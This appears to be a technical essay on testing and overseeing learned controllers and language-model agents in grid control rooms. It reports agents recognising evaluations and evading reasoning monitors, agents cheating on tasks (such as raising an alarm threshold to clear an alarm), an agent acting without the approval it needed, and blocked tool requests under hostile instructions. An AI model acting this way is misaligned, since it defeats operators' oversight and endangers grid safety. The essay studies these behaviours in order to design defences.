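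No findings or remedies appear to be public yet. The first inventories were due in mid-November, and the commission would have to review them before it could order a company to make changes. An inventory would also be of limited use for judging safety unless it included each component's authority, operating envelope and time in fallback, but a regulator needs to know where the models are before it can ask for those details.

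### Learning from failures

Grid companies already have thorough procedures for investigating failures. In North America, NERC's standard PRC-004 gives the owner of a protection system 120 days after a breaker operates to determine whether the protection acted wrongly (a *misoperation*). Once the owner finds the cause, it has 60 days to develop a corrective plan. Owners report misoperations to NERC every quarter. Companies must also send the US Department of Energy a disturbance report after serious events, such as an uncontrolled loss of 300 megawatts of demand for 15 minutes. NERC analyses larger events with the companies involved and publishes the lessons without naming the companies.

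None of these reporting processes is designed to record that a learned component was involved. NERC's categories for the cause of a misoperation include incorrect settings, logic errors, relay failures and communication failures, but not a wrong output from a trained model. If the neural network in the arc-detecting relay caused a bad reconnection, the owner would probably report a settings or logic error, and nobody could later find the case by searching for machine learning. Rules on control-room failures have a similar gap. Companies must report losing the ability to monitor or control the grid for 30 minutes, but this does not cover a controller that keeps running and gives plausible wrong answers.

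No public report of a grid disturbance appears to list a learned component as the cause. This is only weak evidence that such components are safe, because few learned controllers are in service and the reporting forms have no question about them. The documented problems mostly concern cost and accuracy, such as the extreme reserve requirements that California's regression produced before software capped them.

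After an incident involving a neural network controller, investigators would depend on the owner's log and a working copy of the version that was running, because searching the code would not reveal a fault in the network's weights. Such a search can find faults in conventional software. For example, before the blackout of August 2003, the alarm software in an Ohio control room stopped working without warning, and operators did not realise for more than an hour. Engineers later traced the failure to a timing bug after weeks of searching the code.

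NERC could close part of the gap by adding a few questions to its existing forms about whether a learned component advised, acted or checked an action, which version it was, and whether the fallback took over. Reporting near misses would add much more information. At its limit of one dangerous decision in 5,300, the voltage controller would make about 20 dangerous proposals a year but cause only one failure in ten years, so reports limited to failures would include only one in 200 dangerous proposals. Owners may be reluctant to share the rest, since a list of rejected actions could look like evidence against them, but NERC's practice of publishing lessons without company names would make sharing easier.

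## Applying these tests to language-model agents

The components tested so far receive the same kinds of measurement every cycle and return one kind of output. A *language-model agent*, by contrast, is an AI system built on a large language model (a neural network trained mainly on text) that plans and uses tools over many steps to reach a goal. To relieve an overloaded line, an agent might look up the outage schedule, run three power flows, read a switching procedure and then recommend an action. Several of the usual tests require knowing these steps in advance, but the agent chooses them as it works.

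### What control rooms have so far

NREL, the US laboratory that tested the solar-plant controllers, published its plan for a control-room assistant in May 2024. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *eGridGPT*, describe how it should handle an operator's question:

1. The language model reads the question together with live measurements and contingency results, and drafts recommendations that the operator does not see yet.
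2. A simulation of the grid tests the drafts, and software drops those that fail.
3. The operator can add complications, such as a failed communication link, and the simulation runs again.
4. Software removes any recommendation with severe side effects, and the operator decides among the rest.

A person makes the final decision because eGridGPT has no legal accountability and cannot carry out its own suggestions. The only test in the report was of a much easier task, matching equipment names between the real-time grid model and the model that planners use. A small language model did this within a minute, while staff need several weeks. Choi and colleagues then simulated one event on both grid models and got very similar power flows. This could save a lot of office work, but the test doesn't show whether eGridGPT gives good advice on running the grid.

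The second report, *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), describes a system with more freedom. The language model writes its own program to fetch files and start a stability study. If the study shows cascading outages, the model writes another program to search for a change in generation or switching that prevents them. By June 2026 the laboratory, since renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies, had an alarm dashboard that runs on a local model. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) lists remaining hurdles, including training data that lack extreme cases, confidentiality agreements that keep grid data from developers, and utilities' refusal to use the cloud.

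CAISO in California already uses agents daily for paperwork that feeds into operations. It oversees reliability for much of the western United States and receives more than 700 new requests a day to take equipment out of service. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro), a vendor's account of a 2026 panel discussion, reports that the agents review over 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night and flag anomalies. Staff see the evidence and make the final decision. The account does not report how many problems the agents missed.

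Other agents run the study tools that operators would otherwise start by hand. *GridMind* (2025) connects language models to conventional programs for dispatch and outage analysis, and *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies* (2026) does the same with PSS/E, a commercial grid-study package. In both designs the agent chooses the study and a conventional solver does the arithmetic. *Enline* (2026), a case description from Eurelectric, the European electricity industry's association, covers a commercial version. It reports that operators decide 40–65% faster and accept 70–85% of the recommendations, but it does not name a utility or explain how these figures were measured.

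### GridAnchor

Agents can misstate the condition of the grid, and other agents may act on the mistake. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, November 2026) tests a layer that compares agents' statements with grid physics before anything reaches the equipment. Three agents work in a chain. One forecasts demand and renewable output, and another estimates voltages. The third, a very small language model, sets battery power and cuts renewable output every 15 minutes, and states the highest voltage it expects as a result.

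GridAnchor works as follows:

1. It uses a simplified grid model to calculate the voltages that the forecasts imply, and compares them with the claimed and measured voltages.
2. A neural network scores each statement from these differences.
3. Scores from error-free days show how unusual each score is, and software flags the most unusual ones.
4. Software replaces a flagged forecast with the last value that passed, and the later agents answer again. If the dispatch still looks wrong, an optimiser finds the nearest action that keeps voltages within limits, with a safety margin.

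The test grid was a simulated rural network with 97 buses at 20 kilovolts. Its renewable capacity was over four times its peak demand, so without control at least one voltage would be out of limits in 31% of quarter-hours. Bahi and Masrur injected eight kinds of error, including wrong units, swapped locations and stale data. They simulated 16 days three times, with about 126 errors in each run, and gave the other detectors GridAnchor's correction steps.

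| Protection | Share of voltages out of limits | Wrong actions carried out per run | Renewable energy cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0700% | 37.7 | 30.1 MWh |
| Conventional test for bad measurements | 0.0002% | 0 | 32.2 MWh |
| Power flow check | 0.0002% | 0 | 32.2 MWh |
| Correcting every action, without detection | 0 | 0 | 50.0 MWh |
| GridAnchor | 0 | 0 | 32.7 MWh |

Almost any check was far better than none, and GridAnchor's lead over the simple ones is too small to distinguish from chance. In a separate test of detection alone, GridAnchor scored 0.846 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A method that recomputes each answer several times and looks for disagreement scored 0.874 when it was given the size at which a deviation counts as an error. Three runs with about 378 errors produced no wrong action, but this is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.8% in such cases, if the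 cases are independent.

GridAnchor mostly missed stale data that were consistent with each other, and it caught only 27% of the forecaster's own errors on demand at single buses. An error also led it to flag more of the correct statements in the same step, about 17% against 5% in calm steps. The language model had only 0.83 million parameters, and Bahi and Masrur trained it from scratch for this one task, so they caution that a large commercial model may fail in other ways.

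### PJM's position and the case for more autonomy

In October 2026, PJM held a conference on applying AI to its work. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), wrote, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid," and called the operator's discretion more important than ever. Khan does want AI to help plan outages, improve forecasts and train operators, and also warns that "caution cannot be paralysis". CAISO and NREL make the same distinction between assisting operators and running the grid autonomously. In *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, Larson (2026) reported in July that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

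The case for more autonomy starts from the limits of human attention. Choi and colleagues estimate that a transmission operator who normally receives about 1,000 alarms a day could receive more than 100,000, or more than one a second, in a crisis like the Texas storm of February 2021. If a person must approve every action, approvals will be slowest when they are most urgent. Eurelectric attributes missed interventions to the lack of an autonomous agent to run studies, which operators now have to start and interpret one by one. The Swiss balancing tool gives the case for autonomy some support, since operators barely used its advice before Swissgrid let it act.

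But the argument supports autonomous analysis much better than autonomous switching. An agent that sorts alarms badly wastes time and may hide a warning, but operators still have their other screens. During a storm, when past data are scarcest and the grid model is least reliable, bad switching can cause the outage operators are trying to prevent. The Swiss tool also has fast reserve to absorb its errors.

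Lack of knowledge is a weaker objection to language-model agents than it used to be. Behr (2025), in *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge*, reported that the leading models of December 2025 did poorly on questions that grid engineers should be able to answer, but models have improved a great deal since then. NREL planned to test eGridGPT on the exams that North American operators must pass. Those exams are a sensible filter for people, who also go through long supervised training, but passing them would not be enough for an agent, because they do not measure how often it proposes something dangerous in the control room.

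### Requirements without a fixed list

The requirements document for the example voltage controller depended on a short list of actions. Engineers could find the worst one and calculate its effect. An agent that writes its own programs has no such list, because it can do anything its programs' access allows.

The owner can restore a list by letting the agent call only certain tools and enforcing this outside the language model. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tried this on a simulated copy of the Greek transmission grid. A conventional program sits between the model and the tools and enforces four rules:

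- Only listed tools run.
- The agent may take only a limited number of steps.
- An action with outside effects needs an operator's approval.
- Every number in an answer comes from a study tool.

The four rules held in all 1,416 runs, which covered four language models. The main model completed 93.7% of its tasks. When the team removed the program that enforces the rules, the same model carried out all 45 actions that needed approval without getting it, and the study tools supported the numbers in only 39% of its answers. The 1,416 runs repeat the same 118 tasks, so they are weaker statistical evidence than 1,416 different tasks would be. This matters less than usual for the rules, because engineers can also read the program. Reading the program can't confirm the 93.7% completion rate, which would have to be measured again for any other set of tasks.

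A list of permitted tools helps only if each tool is narrow, because a tool that runs any program the agent writes makes the rest of the list pointless. Even a narrow tool can do serious harm. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes a case in which an agent can adjust generators, switch lines and disconnect customers. The agent lowered generator voltage settings after an outage and confirmed with a power flow calculation that two high voltages were back within limits. The requirements would still have to consider the most harmful use of every tool on the list.

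Requirements also assume a bounded set of inputs. Software can check whether demand is between 3,000 and 6,500 megawatts, but an outage note or an operator's message has no such range. Owners can give the agent structured fields instead of free text wherever possible. They can test the remaining text by category, as Mylonas and colleagues did with malformed requests, missing data, failed services and hostile instructions. Under hostile instructions, the model requested unlisted tools 15 times in the main test, and the program blocked every request.

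An agent also chooses which inputs to look at, whereas the voltage controller always receives all its measurements. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) reports that agents put cost ahead of feasibility because the prompt (the written instructions) listed cost first. They also missed a line outage that would have left the grid with no workable dispatch, because they had trouble identifying which lines to examine. The remedy is to run the full set of contingency studies every cycle and give the agent the results whether or not it asks for them.

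### Past events that the model has read about

A backtest should use only information that was available at the time, but a language model may already have learned what happened next from its training text, which probably includes news reports and official inquiries about famous blackouts and storms. In a backtest of 23 December 2022, a model trained on the inquiry into Winter Storm Elliott could prepare for frozen power plants because the outcome was in its training text.

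Past data are clean only if they were recorded after the model's training data end. If the training data end in June 2026, an owner testing in December has six months of clean data and no complete winter. Each newer model moves the date forward, so the clean record stays short. Engineers can alter the dates, names and equipment of old events to make them harder to recognise. They should then ask the model, in a separate session, whether it can name the event. If it can, the event does not count as a test.

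### Simulation when the answer can vary

Language models usually choose among likely next words partly at random, so an agent can give different answers to the same question. The effect may be small on easy tasks. In *AgentiGrid* (2026), an agent set up grid simulations in 120 sessions with four language models and issued the correct commands every time. The paper calls the task relatively simple, and 120 sessions without an error are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1 in 40.

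Variation between runs matters more for testing individual cases than for measuring an overall failure rate. If an owner runs 16,000 different scenarios once each, the agent's random choices average out along with the scenarios, and a test with no failures supports the same limit on the failure rate as before. But if an agent mishandles one particular storm in 5% of attempts, a single run will miss the failure 95% of the time, and the owner needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. The owner should therefore repeat the cases that matter most, such as the recorded storms, and run everything else once.

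### When the agent recognises the test

All of these tests assume that a component behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. This is reasonable for the voltage controller, which was trained only to map measurements to settings, but there is evidence against it for agents built on the newest general models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November 2026 and quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reports more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave worse outside it, but there is no longer a reason to assume that it behaves the same way.

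Suppose the agent recognises 95% of an owner's simulations as tests and is careful in all of them. Of 16,000 clean scenarios, only 800 then show how it behaves when it does not recognise a test. Those 800 support an upper limit on the rate of dangerous proposals of 3 in 800, or 1 in 267, instead of 1 in 5,300. At 105,120 decisions a year, that would allow about 390 dangerous proposals instead of 20. The owner usually doesn't know what share of the tests the agent recognises, so the true limit is also unknown.

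Agents also sometimes reach a target by breaking the rules of the task. A grid agent might, for example, clear an overload alarm by raising the alarm's threshold. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6.2 Astra's system card reports signs that the model recognises evaluations, so its rate in service could be higher.

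None of the scenarios takes place in a control room, and ordinary dispatch may offer fewer chances to cheat. But if the best model cheated at the same 0.8% rate in dispatch, and one cheat in ten left the grid without N-1 security, one in 1,250 of its proposals would be dangerous. That rate would just meet the example controller's limit for an advisory tool, but it would be four times the limit for acting alone. Cheating rates also vary so much between models that replacing one language model with another is a bigger change than retraining the voltage controller on new data, even when the rest of the agent stays the same.

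Owners can make tests harder to recognise by using live data and the same interface as in service. They can also insert test cases at random during normal operation, while a separate program blocks the resulting commands. The agent may still be able to tell a test from real operation under either method. It is safer to rely on limits that hold however the agent behaves, and to use behavioural tests mainly to judge how useful it is.

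### Timing on real equipment

A hardware test of the voltage controller can measure how long one calculation takes, because every calculation has the same length, but an agent's time depends on how many steps it takes. When Mylonas and colleagues switched off their five-step limit, one run made 14 tool calls. If each call took four seconds, five calls would take 20 seconds, which is within the voltage controller's 30-second deadline, but 14 would take 56 seconds and miss it.

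The owner should therefore limit the number of steps and test the slowest run the limit allows, with all the study tools busy, as they would be in a storm. Software outside the agent has to enforce the deadline and discard late answers. If the language model runs on a supplier's computers, the test must also cover a lost connection. These tests are not new in kind, but they rule out using agents for protection, and probably for any task that must finish within a second or two.

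### Shadow mode and a version that stays still

Evidence from a shadow trial applies only to the frozen version that was tested. An agent's version includes the language model's weights, the prompt, the descriptions of its tools, the documents it can look up, the randomness settings and anything it remembers from earlier sessions. Changing one line can matter, as shown by the planning agents that favoured cost because of the order of their instructions.

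Some agents are designed to change themselves. *PFAgent* (2026) recovers from failures by updating its own prompts and rules without retraining the underlying model. *Grid-Mind* (2026), an agent for studying new connections to the grid, saves lessons from its failures for use in later sessions. This is attractive in a planning office, where an engineer reviews each study. In a shadow trial, however, each new lesson would restart the count of clean days, so the voltage controller might never reach the 55 it needs.

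An owner can let the agent write down proposed lessons but keep them out of its instructions until staff release them in a batch, with a new round of tests. The panel that Khuhro describes similarly held that operators' feedback should guide development, because reproducibility and validation matter too much to update a model blindly in a live control room. The owner also needs control of the model, since a supplier can change a hosted one. eGridGPT uses open models that run on the utility's own computers, which solves both this problem and the security one.

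Shadow mode has an extra weakness for agents, because an agent that repeats a recommendation for an hour and sees no change has good evidence that nobody is carrying it out. Simulating the next few hours from the live state also helps here, because the agent then sees its actions take effect in the simulation.

### Checks, tools and logs that the agent cannot reach

An action check remains useful with an agent only if the agent cannot change the check or anything the check depends on. A controller that outputs capacitor positions cannot do this, but an agent that can edit the outage schedule can change which lines the check treats as in service, perhaps by mistake. The check therefore needs its own account, copy of the grid model and source of measurements. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) argues that a check that reads the same data as the agent is not independent of the agent.

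Mylonas and colleagues tested their rules against a permanent record of what ran, not against the model's account of what it had done. An owner should likewise have a separate program write the log, and the agent should have no permission to edit or delete it. The log must hold the full text of every input and tool result, since rerunning the agent may not reproduce the decision. An engineer can still rerun a suspicious case 20 times to see how often the agent chooses the same action.

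The failure budget depends on how often operators miss a bad recommendation, and a fluent explanation may make them miss more. Staged handover therefore needs a new measurement of this miss rate, using planted errors that come with explanations as convincing as the agent's real ones. The 70–85% acceptance rate in Eurelectric's description cannot replace this test, because it does not show whether operators rejected the right 15–30%. DISTRIBUTECH's *Control Room of the Future* describes a workshop intended to prepare a test bed where operators would evaluate new tools, and this test bed may become a shared place to run such trials.

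### An agent with twenty switches

Suppose an owner lets an agent operate 20 switches in the substations of one area. Every 15 minutes it may move one switch or do nothing, and at most four switches may be away from their normal positions at any time. That allows

1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 = 6,196

arrangements. Assume 300 contingencies and the 12 milliseconds per power flow that Manoharan measured. Checking every arrangement at one operating point then takes about six hours on one processor, or seven and a half minutes on 50.

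One cycle goes like this:

1. A separate program with its own measurements runs full N-1 studies on the present arrangement and on each one that is a single move away. There are at most 21, which takes 76 seconds on one processor.
2. The program lists the arrangements that stay within limits. Suppose there are nine.
3. The agent receives the list, the forecasts and the operators' notes, and returns one number from the list.
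4. Another program confirms that the number is on the list, moves the switch and writes the log. The agent has no access to the switches, the list or the log.
5. If the agent returns anything else, or nothing within a minute, the switches stay where they are and the operators get an alarm. If staying put is not on the list, the fallback shifts generation.

The owner needs to trust the agent very little here. An agent that recognises tests, cheats or misreads a note can still only choose among arrangements that passed, so its worst choice wastes money or wears out switches. The grid model or the measurements may still be wrong, as with any check. A series of secure moves may also lead to an arrangement that leaves no secure move when demand rises, so the program should drop any arrangement that fails the check under forecasts for the next two hours.

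The owner should also ask what the agent adds, since a short program could choose the listed arrangement with the lowest line loading. The agent's advantage is that it can read notes, such as one saying that a repair crew is working beside switch 7. In Mylonas and colleagues' tests, a rule-based program completed 82% of the tasks and the main language model 94%. More than half of the rule-based program's failures were on tasks with several steps, which it was not designed to handle. In most of the others, it did not recognise the request. The owner could compare the agent with the short program in the same way.

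The table widens the agent's authority one step at a time. Each row adds to the one above it.

| New authority | Evidence that still holds | Evidence that lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Any arrangement of the 20 switches in one cycle | A live N-1 check of each proposal, in 3.6 seconds | The list made before the agent proposes, and all trials of single moves |
| Adjusting generators and disconnecting customers | The power flow results for each proposal | The study of the worst consequence, and the claim that a proposal that passes is harmless |
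| Writing and running its own programs | Limits enforced on computers that the agent cannot reach | The list of actions and the timing tests, and also the check and the log if the programs can reach them |
| Changing its own instructions | The same outside limits | Every trial of an earlier version |

Twenty switches allow just over a million arrangements, and checking them all for a single operating point would take 44 days on one processor. The program can no longer list the safe choices first, so the agent proposes arrangements and the program checks each one, with a limit on the number of attempts. Moving several switches at once also creates intermediate arrangements that need their own checks.

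The authority to disconnect customers weakens the safety argument most. Disconnecting a town reduces the load on the lines that feed it, so a check on line loadings would allow it. A year of trouble-free decisions with the 20 switches includes no disconnections. The owner would need a separate limit, such as requiring a person's approval for every disconnection. Once the agent can run its own programs, the strength of the evidence depends mostly on computer security, which none of the power flow studies tested.

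### Explanations, questions and cheaper tests

Supporters of agents can fairly reply that an agent can show its reasons, answer questions and work through thousands of cases, whereas a neural network that controls voltage cannot explain a decision. The panel in Khuhro's account held that operators' trust comes from evidence and citations, and that agents can rerun contingency analysis to validate their own recommendations. Choi and colleagues expect people to follow an agent's reasoning by reading the messages agents exchange.

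Explanations help when they contain something that another program can recalculate. Even without injected errors, the dispatch agent in GridAnchor's tests stated a total power cut that did not match its own action in 0.36% of steps. GridAnchor caught all 18 of these mismatches by adding up the real total. A stated reason, such as "I chose this to protect the northern line", cannot be checked this way. It may be true, but it is one more output of the same model. Engineers can test it by removing the northern line's overload from the inputs and seeing whether the choice changes, but the same test works on a neural network that gives no reasons.

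Operators can question a language-model agent, which is an advantage over receiving only a recommendation. An operator can ask what would happen if a particular transformer failed, and the agent can run the study and return the solver's answer. But this takes time, and Swissgrid's operators had too little time to evaluate even a simple purchase. An agent that validates itself also chooses which contingencies to test, and the planning agents missed the line that mattered. Asking questions is therefore most useful before a shift or after an incident, when someone has time for the difficult ones.

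Testing on many more cases is the best part of the reply, because it is cheap. Xia ran 1,500 test episodes for $61, so 16,000 would cost about $650. But those 1,500 episodes covered only 150 different cases, and repeat runs do not add new ones. New cases need new operating points, outages and faulty measurements, which come from the same grid model and repeat its errors. Agents could write many of these cases, including odd combinations that engineers would not think of. This requires no authority over the grid, and a bad test case only wastes a run.
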